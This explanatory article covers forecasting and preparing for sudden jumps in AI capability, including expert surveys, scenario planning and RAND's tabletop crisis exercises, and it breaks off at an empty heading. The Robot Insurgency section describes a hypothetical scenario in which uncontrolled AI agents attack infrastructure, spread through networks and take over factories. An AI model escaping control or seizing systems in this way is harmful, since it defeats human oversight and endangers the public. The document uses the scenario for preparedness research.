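# Planning for sudden jumps in AI capability: what short workshops and exercises can and cannot prepare for

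## What a capability jump is and how people plan for one

A capability jump is a rise in what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do that comes much sooner, or goes much further, than the median forecast. The median forecast is the date or level that a forecaster thinks AI progress is as likely to beat as to miss. Governments, AI companies and researchers prepare for jumps by talking through invented crises, playing long role-playing games, holding planning workshops, and writing down what they will do if a measurable event occurs. Many of these methods come from defence, public health and disaster relief, where people have planned for rare events for decades.

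Whether something counts as a jump depends on what people expected. The same new system can be a jump for a ministry that planned around a slow forecast and no surprise to a researcher who expected faster progress. A jump can also happen without a break in the trend. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored his own and other people's forecasts against eighteen months of results. One of his mistakes was guessing that progress, which had sped up after 2024, would fall partway back to its old rate.

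Some planners also use a much stricter definition. CFG, a European think tank, lists "discontinuous take-off" among the things that might shape AI's future, and defines it as a leading developer going from automating half of its AI research to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in under a month. That would be a jump relative to almost anyone's forecast, but a much smaller advance can also catch a ministry unprepared.

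### Early, but not improbable

Suppose that in late 2026 a forecaster gives these estimates of when AI will be able to carry out a whole cyberattack on a hospital network without human help. The numbers are invented.

| The ability exists by the end of | Probability (invented) |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% |
| 2029 | 22% |
| 2032 | 50% |
| 2038 | 75% |
| 2050 | 90% |

The median is 2032, but the top row gives a one in twelve chance that the ability exists within about a year. People routinely insure against less likely events. A hospital manager who reads only the median row would conclude that there are six years left and put the subject off.

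Someone responsible for many risks is more likely to see at least one ability arrive early. If ten abilities each have an 8% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and the ten are independent, the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. In practice they are not independent, because whatever speeds up one ability tends to speed up others. This lowers the chance that at least one arrives early but makes it more likely that several arrive together.

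### Early arrivals, unforeseen abilities and late discoveries

An ability can arrive earlier than people expected. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is a clear example because forecasters had made numerical predictions about it. Todd predicted that AI would solve 32% of the set by the end of 2026, which was higher than most other panelists' predictions. AI systems reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Everyone involved had already thought about this ability, but they had less time to prepare for it than they expected.

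AI can also gain an ability that nobody had written a forecasting question about, so there is no median forecast to compare it with and probably no plan for it. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, describes the dispute. Some researchers saw abilities emerge sharply as models grew, but Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in a 2023 paper that many of these sharp transitions came from how the tests were scored. A test that gives no credit for near misses shows no progress for a long time and then a sudden success, even when a finer score would show steady improvement. If they are right, better measurement would make some unforeseen abilities foreseeable, though not those that nobody thought to measure.

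Finally, an ability can exist for some time before the people who need to respond find out. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it is used in widely available products, and when it has measurable effects on society. Outsiders may not know about the capability until those products appear.

A case from November 2026 is partly an example of this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI itself accounted for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% in even their most aggressive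 model. They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. Still, the acceleration was under way inside one company before some professional forecasters had estimated it.

### How likely experts think rapid progress is

The most quoted figures, 23% for rapid AI progress by 2030 and 28% for slow, come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and "superforecasters", who have unusually good forecasting records on other questions. Panelists read three descriptions of the world in 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. In the "slow" one, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform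 society.

The survey asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match, so these figures are not quite probabilities. In the corrected wording, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The blogger titotal explains why the difference matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute changed its report in response.

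Suppose one panelist is certain that 2030 will look middling, and that 23% of colleagues will call it rapid, 28% slow and 49% moderate. That panelist would answer 23% for rapid while giving a rapid world no chance at all. Suppose another panelist sees a 23% chance of a world so plainly rapid that everyone calls it rapid, and a 77% chance of one that nobody calls rapid. That panelist would also answer 23%, so the average doesn't distinguish between the two beliefs.

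*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey (2025)* makes a separate objection, that even the slow scenario describes something close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Panelists who expected much less had no option that described their view, and this may have pushed answers upwards. The question asked only for the best match, which partly answers the objection, because someone who expected a standstill could still choose "slow". But nobody can tell from the answers how much the choice of scenarios affected them. The safest reading is that experts take rapid progress by 2030 seriously, and the two percentages should not be used in a calculation as they stand.

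A later survey of the same panel, in April and May 2026, asked when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives a one in five chance by 2039, eleven years before the median date, though only roughly, because medians of separate answers don't strictly multiply.

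The same wave also shows how quickly a median forecast can become outdated. METR measures an AI system's "time horizon", the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, expressed in hours of expert human work. When the survey opened, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The research group Epoch AI later judged that model to be about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws.

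Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. The widest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, which Todd had given a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. LEAP's experts were much closer. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Eighteen months of errors in one direction suggest that planners should take seriously the chance of capabilities arriving much earlier than the median forecast, though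 they don't prove that the next eighteen months will go the same way, because the forecasts shared assumptions and missed together.

### What the forecasts are good for

Sarma and colleagues reviewed the main methods of forecasting AGI and rated the robustness of each kind of signal. Language models drafted most of the review, and the human researchers revised it and checked the citations. The review gives high ratings to growth in computing power, capital investment and the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates. It rates predictions of a specific year low, because nobody has a track record of predicting AGI and small changes in the assumptions can change the predicted year a lot.

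A median forecast depends on who is asked and how the milestone is defined, and the definition alone can move it by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour, which sounds nearly the same, it was 2116. On the forecasting site Metaculus, under a definition that sets a lower bar, the median was about 2033 in early 2026. Experts also differ a great deal. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty.

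Sarma and colleagues therefore advise planners to stop optimising around a date and use forecasts to build scenarios. They compare this to defence planning. Military planners may argue about how likely a war over Taiwan is, but they prepare for one without waiting to agree. They pick situations that are plausible, consequential and difficult, and work out responses.

This is called scenario planning, and it means working out decisions for several described futures without having to say which is most likely. Forecasters fail if their probabilities turn out badly wrong, while scenario planners fail if the real event calls for a decision that nobody had thought through. A scenario that never comes true may still have been useful. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, took this approach for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It described four classes of future for 2030, starting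 with one in which progress stalls, and judged all four plausible.

CFG's method shows how building scenarios differs from prediction. Its team listed 25 factors that might matter to policymakers and cut them to nine that were reasonably independent of one another. Each became a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold, or whether the US lead over China is under a year. That gave 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team removed those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, such as an all-out US–China arms race without automated AI research, and grouped the rest into about ten archetypes. It also dropped the case in which powerful open-weight models spread without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because the misuse cases were more useful to policymakers. (Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, so its maker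 cannot withdraw it.) A forecaster could not leave out a future because it was less useful, and scenarios chosen this way are not a fair sample of what might happen.

### Whether a jump in ability is a jump in effects

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026) argue that human and organisational change, more than capability, will set the pace of AI's effects. They accept that AI is transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. They want institutional reform, and they call the resilience of society the most neglected defence against AI risks.

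There is decent evidence for this. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where electricity raised productivity only two to four decades after it was first adopted. Todd, who argues that people underestimated AI, agrees that large effects on output and employment have not appeared. However, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two had passed $100 billion by July, so at least one kind of adoption has also been faster than forecast.

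The disagreement matters less for some harms than for others, because a criminal group that wants to break into hospitals only has to reorganise itself, whereas economic change requires millions of people to reorganise their work. Sarma and colleagues therefore want security measures to follow demonstrated capabilities and labour policy to follow observed effects on jobs, but they add that work on things like retraining programmes has to start early because they take years to build. They also concede to the sceptics that whether a new hacking ability helps attackers depends on practical barriers as well as on the model.

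### The tools

A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion of a fictional crisis. A facilitator reads out events as the crisis unfolds, and players in assigned roles, which may be their real jobs, say what they would do. Nobody moves any real equipment. In the Day After exercise, RAND's format for AI, players face a crisis in two turns and then ask what someone should have done earlier. Organisers usually record what an exercise showed in an after-action report. Agencies also write these reports after real emergencies.

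A playbook is a written list of who does what once a given event occurs. A useful one names people, lists their deputies and phone numbers, and attaches the draft order or announcement. Some authors call it a runbook.

Playbooks rely on thresholds, which are measurable conditions, fixed in advance, that set off an agreed response. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise a slow timeline if AI systems complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI automates more than half of AI research. Yet the same review is wary of automatic "trip wires". AI has already passed professional examinations and exhausted tests that were supposed to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any single one. People argue about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody could specify beforehand. The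 two positions are compatible if crossing a threshold obliges people to meet and reassess but leaves them to decide what to do, although this is slower than a trip wire.

In backcasting, participants start from a described future, such as one in which hospitals stayed open through a wave of AI-run attacks, and work backward to what someone must have done a year before, and a year before that. This tends to reveal tasks with long lead times, which people easily miss when they forecast from the present.

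A no-regret measure is a step worth taking whichever scenario comes true. Sarma and colleagues include technical expertise in government, the capacity to test AI systems, and the tracking of capability trends among these measures. Tested hospital backups would also qualify, because they protect against data loss from ordinary crime and accidents such as burst pipes.

### When a response comes too late

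Response time is the time needed to detect a change, decide what to do and carry it out. A response is in time only if

detection + decision + execution < time until harm.

Time is counted from when the ability first exists, whether or not anyone has announced it. In an invented example, criminals begin using a new hacking ability against hospitals 60 days after the first system has it. The figures in the table are also invented.

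| Days needed for | No preparation | After a workshop | After a workshop and follow-up work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Decision | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Execution | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Total | 95 | 75 | 55 |

Without preparation, the response comes 35 days late. A workshop can make the decision much faster. Participants settle who has the authority, work through objections while nothing is at stake, and leave with a draft order. In this example, that saves 20 days, but the hospitals are still 15 days late. Even with an instant decision, they would take 70 days.

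A workshop can reveal that a contract for emergency software repairs is missing, but execution time shrinks only if people act afterwards, for example by signing that contract or hiring the technicians. Detection time is even harder to reduce. A workshop can settle who watches for the ability and who calls whom, which may save a few days, but finding out what a new model can do requires tests, skilled testers and access to the model. If the ability goes unnoticed inside a company for two months, the 60 days will have passed before anyone uses the playbook.

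The time available can also increase. If a developer holds a model back while hospitals repair their software, or if rivals need longer to build an equivalent, the 60 days may become 120, and then even the unprepared response arrives in time.

### When preparation is worth its cost

Preparation pays, on average, when

probability of the event × avoidable loss > cost of preparing.

Suppose a hospital group can spend $2 million on preparation that would avoid $50 million in losses if the attacks come (these figures are also invented). The break-even probability of the attacks is 2/50, or 4%.

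| Probability of the event | Expected loss avoided | Worth $2 million? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.5 million | No |
| 4% | $2 million | Break-even |
| 8% | $4 million | Yes |
| 25% | $12.5 million | Yes |

The manager who had only the median could not use this table, because it requires the probability of an early arrival. With the 8% from the invented forecast, the answer is to prepare, but that depends on the 8% being accurate. Lifland and colleagues' most aggressive model gave a speed-up a probability of under 4%, and a few months later they inferred that it had happened. Anyone using that figure in this calculation would have decided not to prepare.

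This calculation depends on the previous one because it counts only avoidable damage, and much of the damage still happens if the response arrives late. If the preparation saves only $10 million, the break-even probability rises from 4% to 20%, and an 8% chance no longer justifies the money. A no-regret measure lowers the break-even probability. If the same $2 million also brings $1.5 million of benefits even if no jump happens, only $0.5 million of the cost has to be justified by the possibility of a jump, and the break-even probability falls from 4% to 1%. People who disagree strongly about AI timelines can both approve a measure like that.

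A well-known weakness of the formula is that a large enough loss justifies any preparation. If the loss is $50 billion instead of $50 million, the break-even probability falls to 0.004%, far below what anyone can estimate. Sarma and colleagues raise this objection to the common argument that under-preparing is always worse than over-preparing. Money and attention spent on a speculative scenario are not available for present problems, and badly designed rules can favour large incumbents or hold back defensive uses of AI. These harms are diffuse and hard to count. Passing the test is therefore not enough when budgets are limited. If another $2 million project would avoid $80 million of losses at the same 8%, the hospital group should fund that one first.

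## RAND's two-hour crisis meetings

RAND runs short tabletop exercises in which players advise the president of the United States during an invented AI crisis. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue that the effects of AGI could be so large, and are so hard to specify, that the US government will probably develop policy mainly in response to crises and particular incidents rather than through rules made beforehand. Exercises can still help officials prepare for a crisis whose date and details they don't know, by having them work out what information and capabilities they would need and which plans should already exist.

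RAND adapted the Day After format from its earlier exercises on nuclear proliferation and, in 1995, on information warfare, according to its *Strategic Information Warfare*. In October 2025 Girven, one of the researchers behind the AI version, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios over the previous year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 or 14 players per two-hour run. By 2026 RAND had run hundreds of these simulations, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

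### How a game runs

Between 10 and 16 players sit as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who meet to agree on advice for the president. RAND picks the players for their careers and knowledge. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. Each player represents the interests of an assigned post but does not have to imitate anyone who has held it.

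In the first turn, an expert briefs the group on a crisis, using invented intelligence reports and public information, and answers questions. The players then discuss what the crisis means for national security, what the government should try to achieve, and what each option might lead to. Their fictional staffs present the initial options, which RAND has written.

The second turn opens with another briefing. Usually the crisis has worsened, though sometimes it has only gone in an unexpected direction. The players go through their options again, and at the end the facilitator asks what they now think of their first-turn decisions. Some groups also try backcasting from the crisis.

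Scenarios are normally set 12 to 18 months in the future. Apart from the events in the scenario, players assume that technology, geopolitics, domestic politics and the known weaknesses of computer systems are much as they are today. Players do not prepare, which makes a game easy to repeat with many kinds of people. Smith and colleagues wanted this because nobody knows whose experience will matter in an AI crisis.

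A notetaker records the discussion, and RAND analysts later sort the notes from several runs into three categories. A "key issue" is a question that the players' decisions depended on, such as who launched an attack. A "capability" is something they wished the government could do, such as tracing the attack to its source. A "playbook" is a plan, such as one for contacting other governments once the source is known. Notetakers also write down capabilities and playbooks that the discussion only implied, so some items on the published lists may be RAND's interpretation rather than something a player asked for.

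### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The exercise is set in late 2025 or early 2026, a little nearer to the present than usual. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack has hit computer-controlled equipment, including driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players must decide how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

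A week later in the story, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. (An AI agent is a system that can take a series of actions on its own.) The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They have not communicated with anyone, and nobody knows what their goals are.

In every run, the first turn became an argument about the culprit, because the players wanted quite different things depending on the answer.

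| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured | What this means for relations with China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Confrontation |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | China should join |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly, before the agent spreads | Close and rapid cooperation |

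The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive. The United States can hardly rush forces towards the Taiwan Strait while asking China to open up about what is happening on its networks. Advisers who are 60% sure that China did it therefore can't hedge by combining the two. If the government mobilised against China and the attacker turned out to be a rogue agent, the United States would have antagonised the country whose help it needed most.

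Players in all four runs therefore suggested investing in the ability to analyse and attribute AI-enabled attacks quickly. They also wanted to know whether an attack was deliberate or accidental, and whether more were coming. They said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive and disruptive measures. That is dangerous because early in a crisis a government is likely to be unsure who attacked it and what comes next.

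They did find some measures that they would take whoever was responsible:

- strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems
- cutting off data centres that the attackers might have compromised
- making plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles.

Smith and colleagues call these no-regret responses, but they use the term more narrowly than usual. They mean that once an attack has happened, the measures make sense whoever or whatever was behind it. Cutting off a data centre is expensive and would be pointless in a year without an attack. Better cyberdefences and a written plan for dealing with dangerous robots come closer to the usual meaning, because a government could want both even if AI progress stalled.

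### What the players found missing

Every group wanted to shut down machines that the attackers might have infected, but doubted that the government could do it. Shutting down every machine would itself cause a disaster. To shut down only some, officials would need to know which machines are in use, which are vulnerable, and whom to call at the companies that make and operate them. Many of the robots might be imported, so some of those companies would be abroad. Some players suggested building physical switches into the machines, since it was unclear how to shut down a machine that was already compromised. In two runs, players who worked backwards from the crisis raised security and civil rights concerns about putting such switches in large numbers of products.

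Players had the same trouble with infrastructure. They wanted to take the most vulnerable systems offline before the attack reached them, but they didn't know which ones were most vulnerable, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. The list covers whole sectors, so planners can't use it to decide which water plant to disconnect first or to estimate how many people would lose their supply. Players also asked for estimates of the social and economic side effects of their emergency measures.

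The players also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, ways to deter hostile states from exploiting the chaos, and a private channel to China for discussing rogue AI. Officials would have to set up that channel before a crisis. The players wanted rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks, and some idea of what it might be trying to do. Their ideas for fighting back ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. At least some players in every run also wanted a playbook for continuing to develop AI during the attack, because they thought only AI-enabled defences would cope with such attacks. Isolating data centres or disabling electronics can conflict with that aim, because AI-enabled defences run in data centres too.

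In two runs, the players disagreed about what to tell the public. Some thought civilians should help, possibly by destroying machines that might be dangerous. Others objected that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Both groups agreed that the government needed a plan for public messages, but a communications office can't write one until someone decides what civilians should do.

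The number of groups that raised a point is a poor guide to its importance. In all four runs, players recommended responses that required companies, allies and civil society to coordinate on a large scale. Only one group pointed out that the rogue agents would probably have compromised the world's telephone and data networks, so officials might be unable to reach any of these people. If that group was right, the other three had recommended plans they could not have carried out. This is a good reason to run the same scenario several times, and it suggests that four runs are too few to be confident that players have found the main flaws.

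Many players thought that by the second turn an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread too far. The harm had occurred before detection was complete, and a faster meeting would not have changed that. The players therefore emphasized capabilities and backups that have to be in place before the crisis.

### Who played

Smith and colleagues published a breakdown of the players in each run. "Principals" are people who have held senior posts, such as deputy secretary of a department.

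| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Analysts made up 33 of the 50 players, and the third group had only one person with government experience, so the results don't reliably show what American officials would do in a crisis. But the main findings (the argument over the culprit, the doubts about shutting machines down, and the wish for cooperation with China in the second turn) came up in all four runs, including the fourth, whose players were all current or former officials. Those findings, at least, don't depend on the players being mostly analysts. Smith and colleagues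 do not say which groups raised the points that came up in only one or two runs, so those points might reflect who was in the group.

To find players, RAND began with officials whose current or last office dealt with AI policy, added people from agencies that AGI might affect, and then followed up recommendations and invited policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. This approach probably makes it easier to recruit people who already take the subject seriously than people who think it is a distraction. The groups may therefore have been unlikely to encounter some realistic obstacles in a crisis, such as a Treasury secretary who refuses to believe the briefing.

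The table also has no row for companies. The players wanted to know which machines a manufacturer could switch off remotely, and how quickly an AI developer could analyse a captured model. Engineers at those companies could have answered some of these questions on the spot or explained that nobody knows. Smith and colleagues also don't list Homeland Security among the departments that supplied players, although the players relied on its list of sectors. Some of the questions that seemed to have no answer may have gone unanswered only because the people who knew weren't there.

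### A claim of AGI and an engineered virus

Robot Insurgency is about losing control of AI, and a capability jump is only part of its background. In Two Moonshots, the players must respond to a claim that a jump has happened. RAND has also run a scenario called Cyber Surprise, which Girven listed in October 2025 among those that later reports would cover.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the exercise. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company tells the government that it has passed a performance threshold it claims represents AGI, and asks for direct support.

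The players had to judge whether either of these things was credible without any independent way to check. An American company that wants public support has an obvious reason to exaggerate. But if the claim is true, spending months checking it might waste whatever lead the country has. Players therefore wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI gives a lasting advantage to the first country that builds it.

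This became the central issue in the discussion. Players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted an aggressive response, fast enough that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider steps that helped American developers but risked destabilising relations with China. Players who worried more about the technology's safety were prepared to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. How much time the players thought they had depended on how they defined AGI, a choice that moved the forecast date by decades in section 1's surveys. Their definitions also changed what they advised the president to do.

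Players also debated what was holding AI companies back. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or classified government data. The government could share data much sooner than anyone could build a power station, so a president who believed in the 12-month deadline would have fewer options than the discussion might suggest.

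Viral Uplift is the largest of these series with a published player count. It had ten runs and 119 players, including senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), somebody accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to create. The virus causes a pandemic while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

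The players disagreed about whether AI makes existing biological threats worse or changes their nature, and the answer affects where a government should intervene. It can restrict AI models, which also hinders legitimate science and business, or it can focus on the people and groups likely to misuse them. Players also struggled to decide what should count as grounds for escalation against another state.

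Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This is a much stronger candidate for a no-regret measure than anything in Robot Insurgency, because it speeds up the detection of unusual clusters of infections whether the virus came from an AI-assisted laboratory or from bats.

### Three European governments and an open-weight model

RAND Europe worked with the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI) and Mila (a research institute in Quebec) to run exercises in this format for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report on one exercise in each country in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. Fifteen to twenty officials played members of a national cabinet.

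In the first turn, criminals are using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The cabinet has publicly backed and funded the company that makes it. This gives ministers some influence over the company, which can restrict who uses the model, add safeguards and share information about the attacks. It also makes them reluctant to act, because acting against a national champion would mean admitting a failure and would do political and economic damage. Ministers have no reliable way to test FlowGPT themselves, so they depend on the developer's assessment of how dangerous it is.

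In the second turn, a competitor releases an open-weight model with the same abilities as FlowGPT and few safety constraints. Criminals who lose access to FlowGPT can run the new model on computers they control, where no company can see or refuse their requests. The competitor could publish a safer version, but criminals would have no reason to install it. Persuading FlowGPT's makers to tighten access might have been the cabinet's best move in the first turn, but it would now mainly inconvenience lawful users.

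Any measure that works through a developer stops being effective once somebody releases an equivalent model with open weights. After that, officials can still protect vulnerable systems, warn the organisations most at risk and cooperate with other countries. Ministers who spend the time before such a release debating how serious the problem is may lose the chance to act through the developer before they agree.

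The officials did spend much of their time on that debate. Criminals attack computer systems every day, and a wave of AI-enabled attacks might at first look like an unusually bad month. Players argued over whether they faced a national crisis or a routine operational problem, so they asked for escalation thresholds agreed in advance. As a hypothetical example, a government might decide that the cabinet meets if cyberattacks close the emergency departments of five hospitals within 48 hours. Ministers could then start by deciding how to respond.

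This should shorten the decision, but someone still has to track how many hospitals have closed. The officials found that their national agencies lacked a baseline assessment of how exposed government systems and critical infrastructure were, so they could not tell which ones to protect first. A threshold based on damage also sets off a response only after hospitals have closed. A threshold based on what a model can do in tests could set one off earlier, but people would argue about what the test means, which is the difficulty that Sarma and colleagues see in automatic trip wires. A government could use both thresholds, requiring officials to investigate after a worrying test result and the cabinet to meet after actual damage.

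The officials thought that practical information for the most exposed organisations was more useful than either broad public warnings or silence. They wanted international arrangements that governments could activate quickly, because they had found negotiation too slow once the crisis had begun. They were unsure whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with close allies or also with possible adversaries. They also wanted governments to use public funding and purchasing as leverage to get more information from developers. That suggestion is unusually easy to act on, because a ministry can put a disclosure requirement into its next contract with an AI company.

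### How much the games can establish

RAND wants these exercises to improve players' decision-making in a crisis and to produce research data. Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness", and also treats the notes as a "growing empirical base" on how people reason about AGI. A game could achieve one of these aims and fail at the other. For example, a player whose group spent two hours failing to agree on a response to a cyberattack may go back to work and ask who in the department has the authority to disconnect a network, which would be useful even if the notes contained nothing new.

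As research, the games mostly produce lists of what players wanted, which is weak evidence that those things would work. The Robot Insurgency players asked for a private channel to China, but nobody played China, so the game didn't test whether China would answer. They also asked for a way to shut down infected machines, but no engineer tried to shut one down. The lists are best read as questions for specialists to investigate. Smith and colleagues present theirs in roughly this way, as an initial view and as areas for further research and investment.

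The choice of scenario also shapes the list. Robot Insurgency deliberately emphasised loss of control because the possible harm is so large, and its players asked for weapons against rogue AI agents. This can help a government see what it would need if the scenario came true, but not how likely the scenario is. A vivid story can make people confuse the two, and Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, accuses AI companies of benefiting from this confusion in their own rehearsals. RAND paid for Robot Insurgency partly with philanthropic gifts, including some from Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both prominent funders of work on AI risk. RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations.

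Holding the rest of the world fixed is reasonable for a two-hour game, since players who had to learn about a whole imaginary society would have no time left for the crisis. But it makes some scenarios hard to believe. Progress that produced AI agents able to take over factories around the world would probably also give defenders better tools, change how companies run their networks, and perhaps make the public more alarmed about AI before the first attack. Players asked for AI-enabled defences, which might already exist in a consistent version of that world. The fixed background could also make the crisis look too easy to manage, since a real government might face several AI-related emergencies at once. Longer games can let the world change as the players act.

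The timetable is also artificial. Players in the first turn said they badly needed to know who was behind the attack, and RAND told them at the start of the second. In a real crisis, investigators might still disagree after a month, and the cabinet would have to choose between incompatible responses without knowing who was responsible. In the game, once players learned that the attackers were rogue agents, every group wanted to cooperate with China, which largely settled the direction of policy. Knowing sooner would have shortened the decision, but most of the problems of carrying it out would have remained, because the players had no channel to China, no reliable way to shut down machines and no proven means of counterattack.

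None of these exercises had a comparison group. Perhaps the same people would have listed the same needs after reading a short briefing paper or talking to a cybersecurity specialist for an hour, since backup systems and secure communications are unsurprising suggestions. RAND could find out what the game adds by randomly assigning people to play it or read the briefing, then asking independent experts to judge their plans without knowing who had done which. It would have to test both groups on a new scenario some months later to find out whether players become better at handling crises.

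Smith and colleagues planned follow-up runs of Robot Insurgency in which players could attribute the attack quickly, or the country had already invested in protecting its infrastructure, to see whether this helped. They also considered giving players finished playbooks to criticise. The repeat runs could show which capability makes the most difference to a discussion, especially if some groups played without it. Criticising playbooks would catch obvious mistakes, such as a plan that relies on a telephone network the attackers have disabled. Neither exercise would show that a playbook works outside the meeting room, because that requires trying it, by ringing the emergency numbers at night or disconnecting a real but unimportant system. RAND does not appear to have published results from any of these follow-up runs.

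Part of the promised comparison across scenarios has appeared. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) draws on 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026, using one scenario about an economic crisis and another about business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could put whole categories of workers out of a job faster than existing safety nets could cope. The two scenarios cover closely related subjects, though, and the comparison leaves out the games about cyberattacks, engineered viruses and competition with China. Like the earlier reports, it records what participants believed was necessary.

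Even without a full synthesis, the separate reports show a recurring request for the ability to assess AI. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted the government to be able to analyse AI models quickly, players in Two Moonshots wanted to check companies' and countries' claims about AI, and the European officials wanted to evaluate risks without relying on the developer. Many of the Robot Insurgency players thought the government might have to borrow expertise from AI companies, because most of the experts work there, but this is the kind of dependence that troubled the European officials.

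This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because related teams designed all three scenarios and in each one withheld reliable information about the AI system at the start, so players would naturally ask for it. The stronger argument for the capacity to test AI systems is that it is a no-regret measure, as Sarma and colleagues hold. Even if AI progress is slow, officials need to know which companies' claims are unreliable.

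## Long role-playing games about an AI race

In RAND's two-hour meetings, every player advises the same government, so nothing they decide can provoke a rival. Longer games put some players in charge of rival governments and AI companies, so one team's move changes the problem another team faces in the next round. Two well-documented examples are Intelligence Rising, which grew out of work in Cambridge and Oxford, and an exercise by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit group of AI forecasters.

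### The rules of Intelligence Rising

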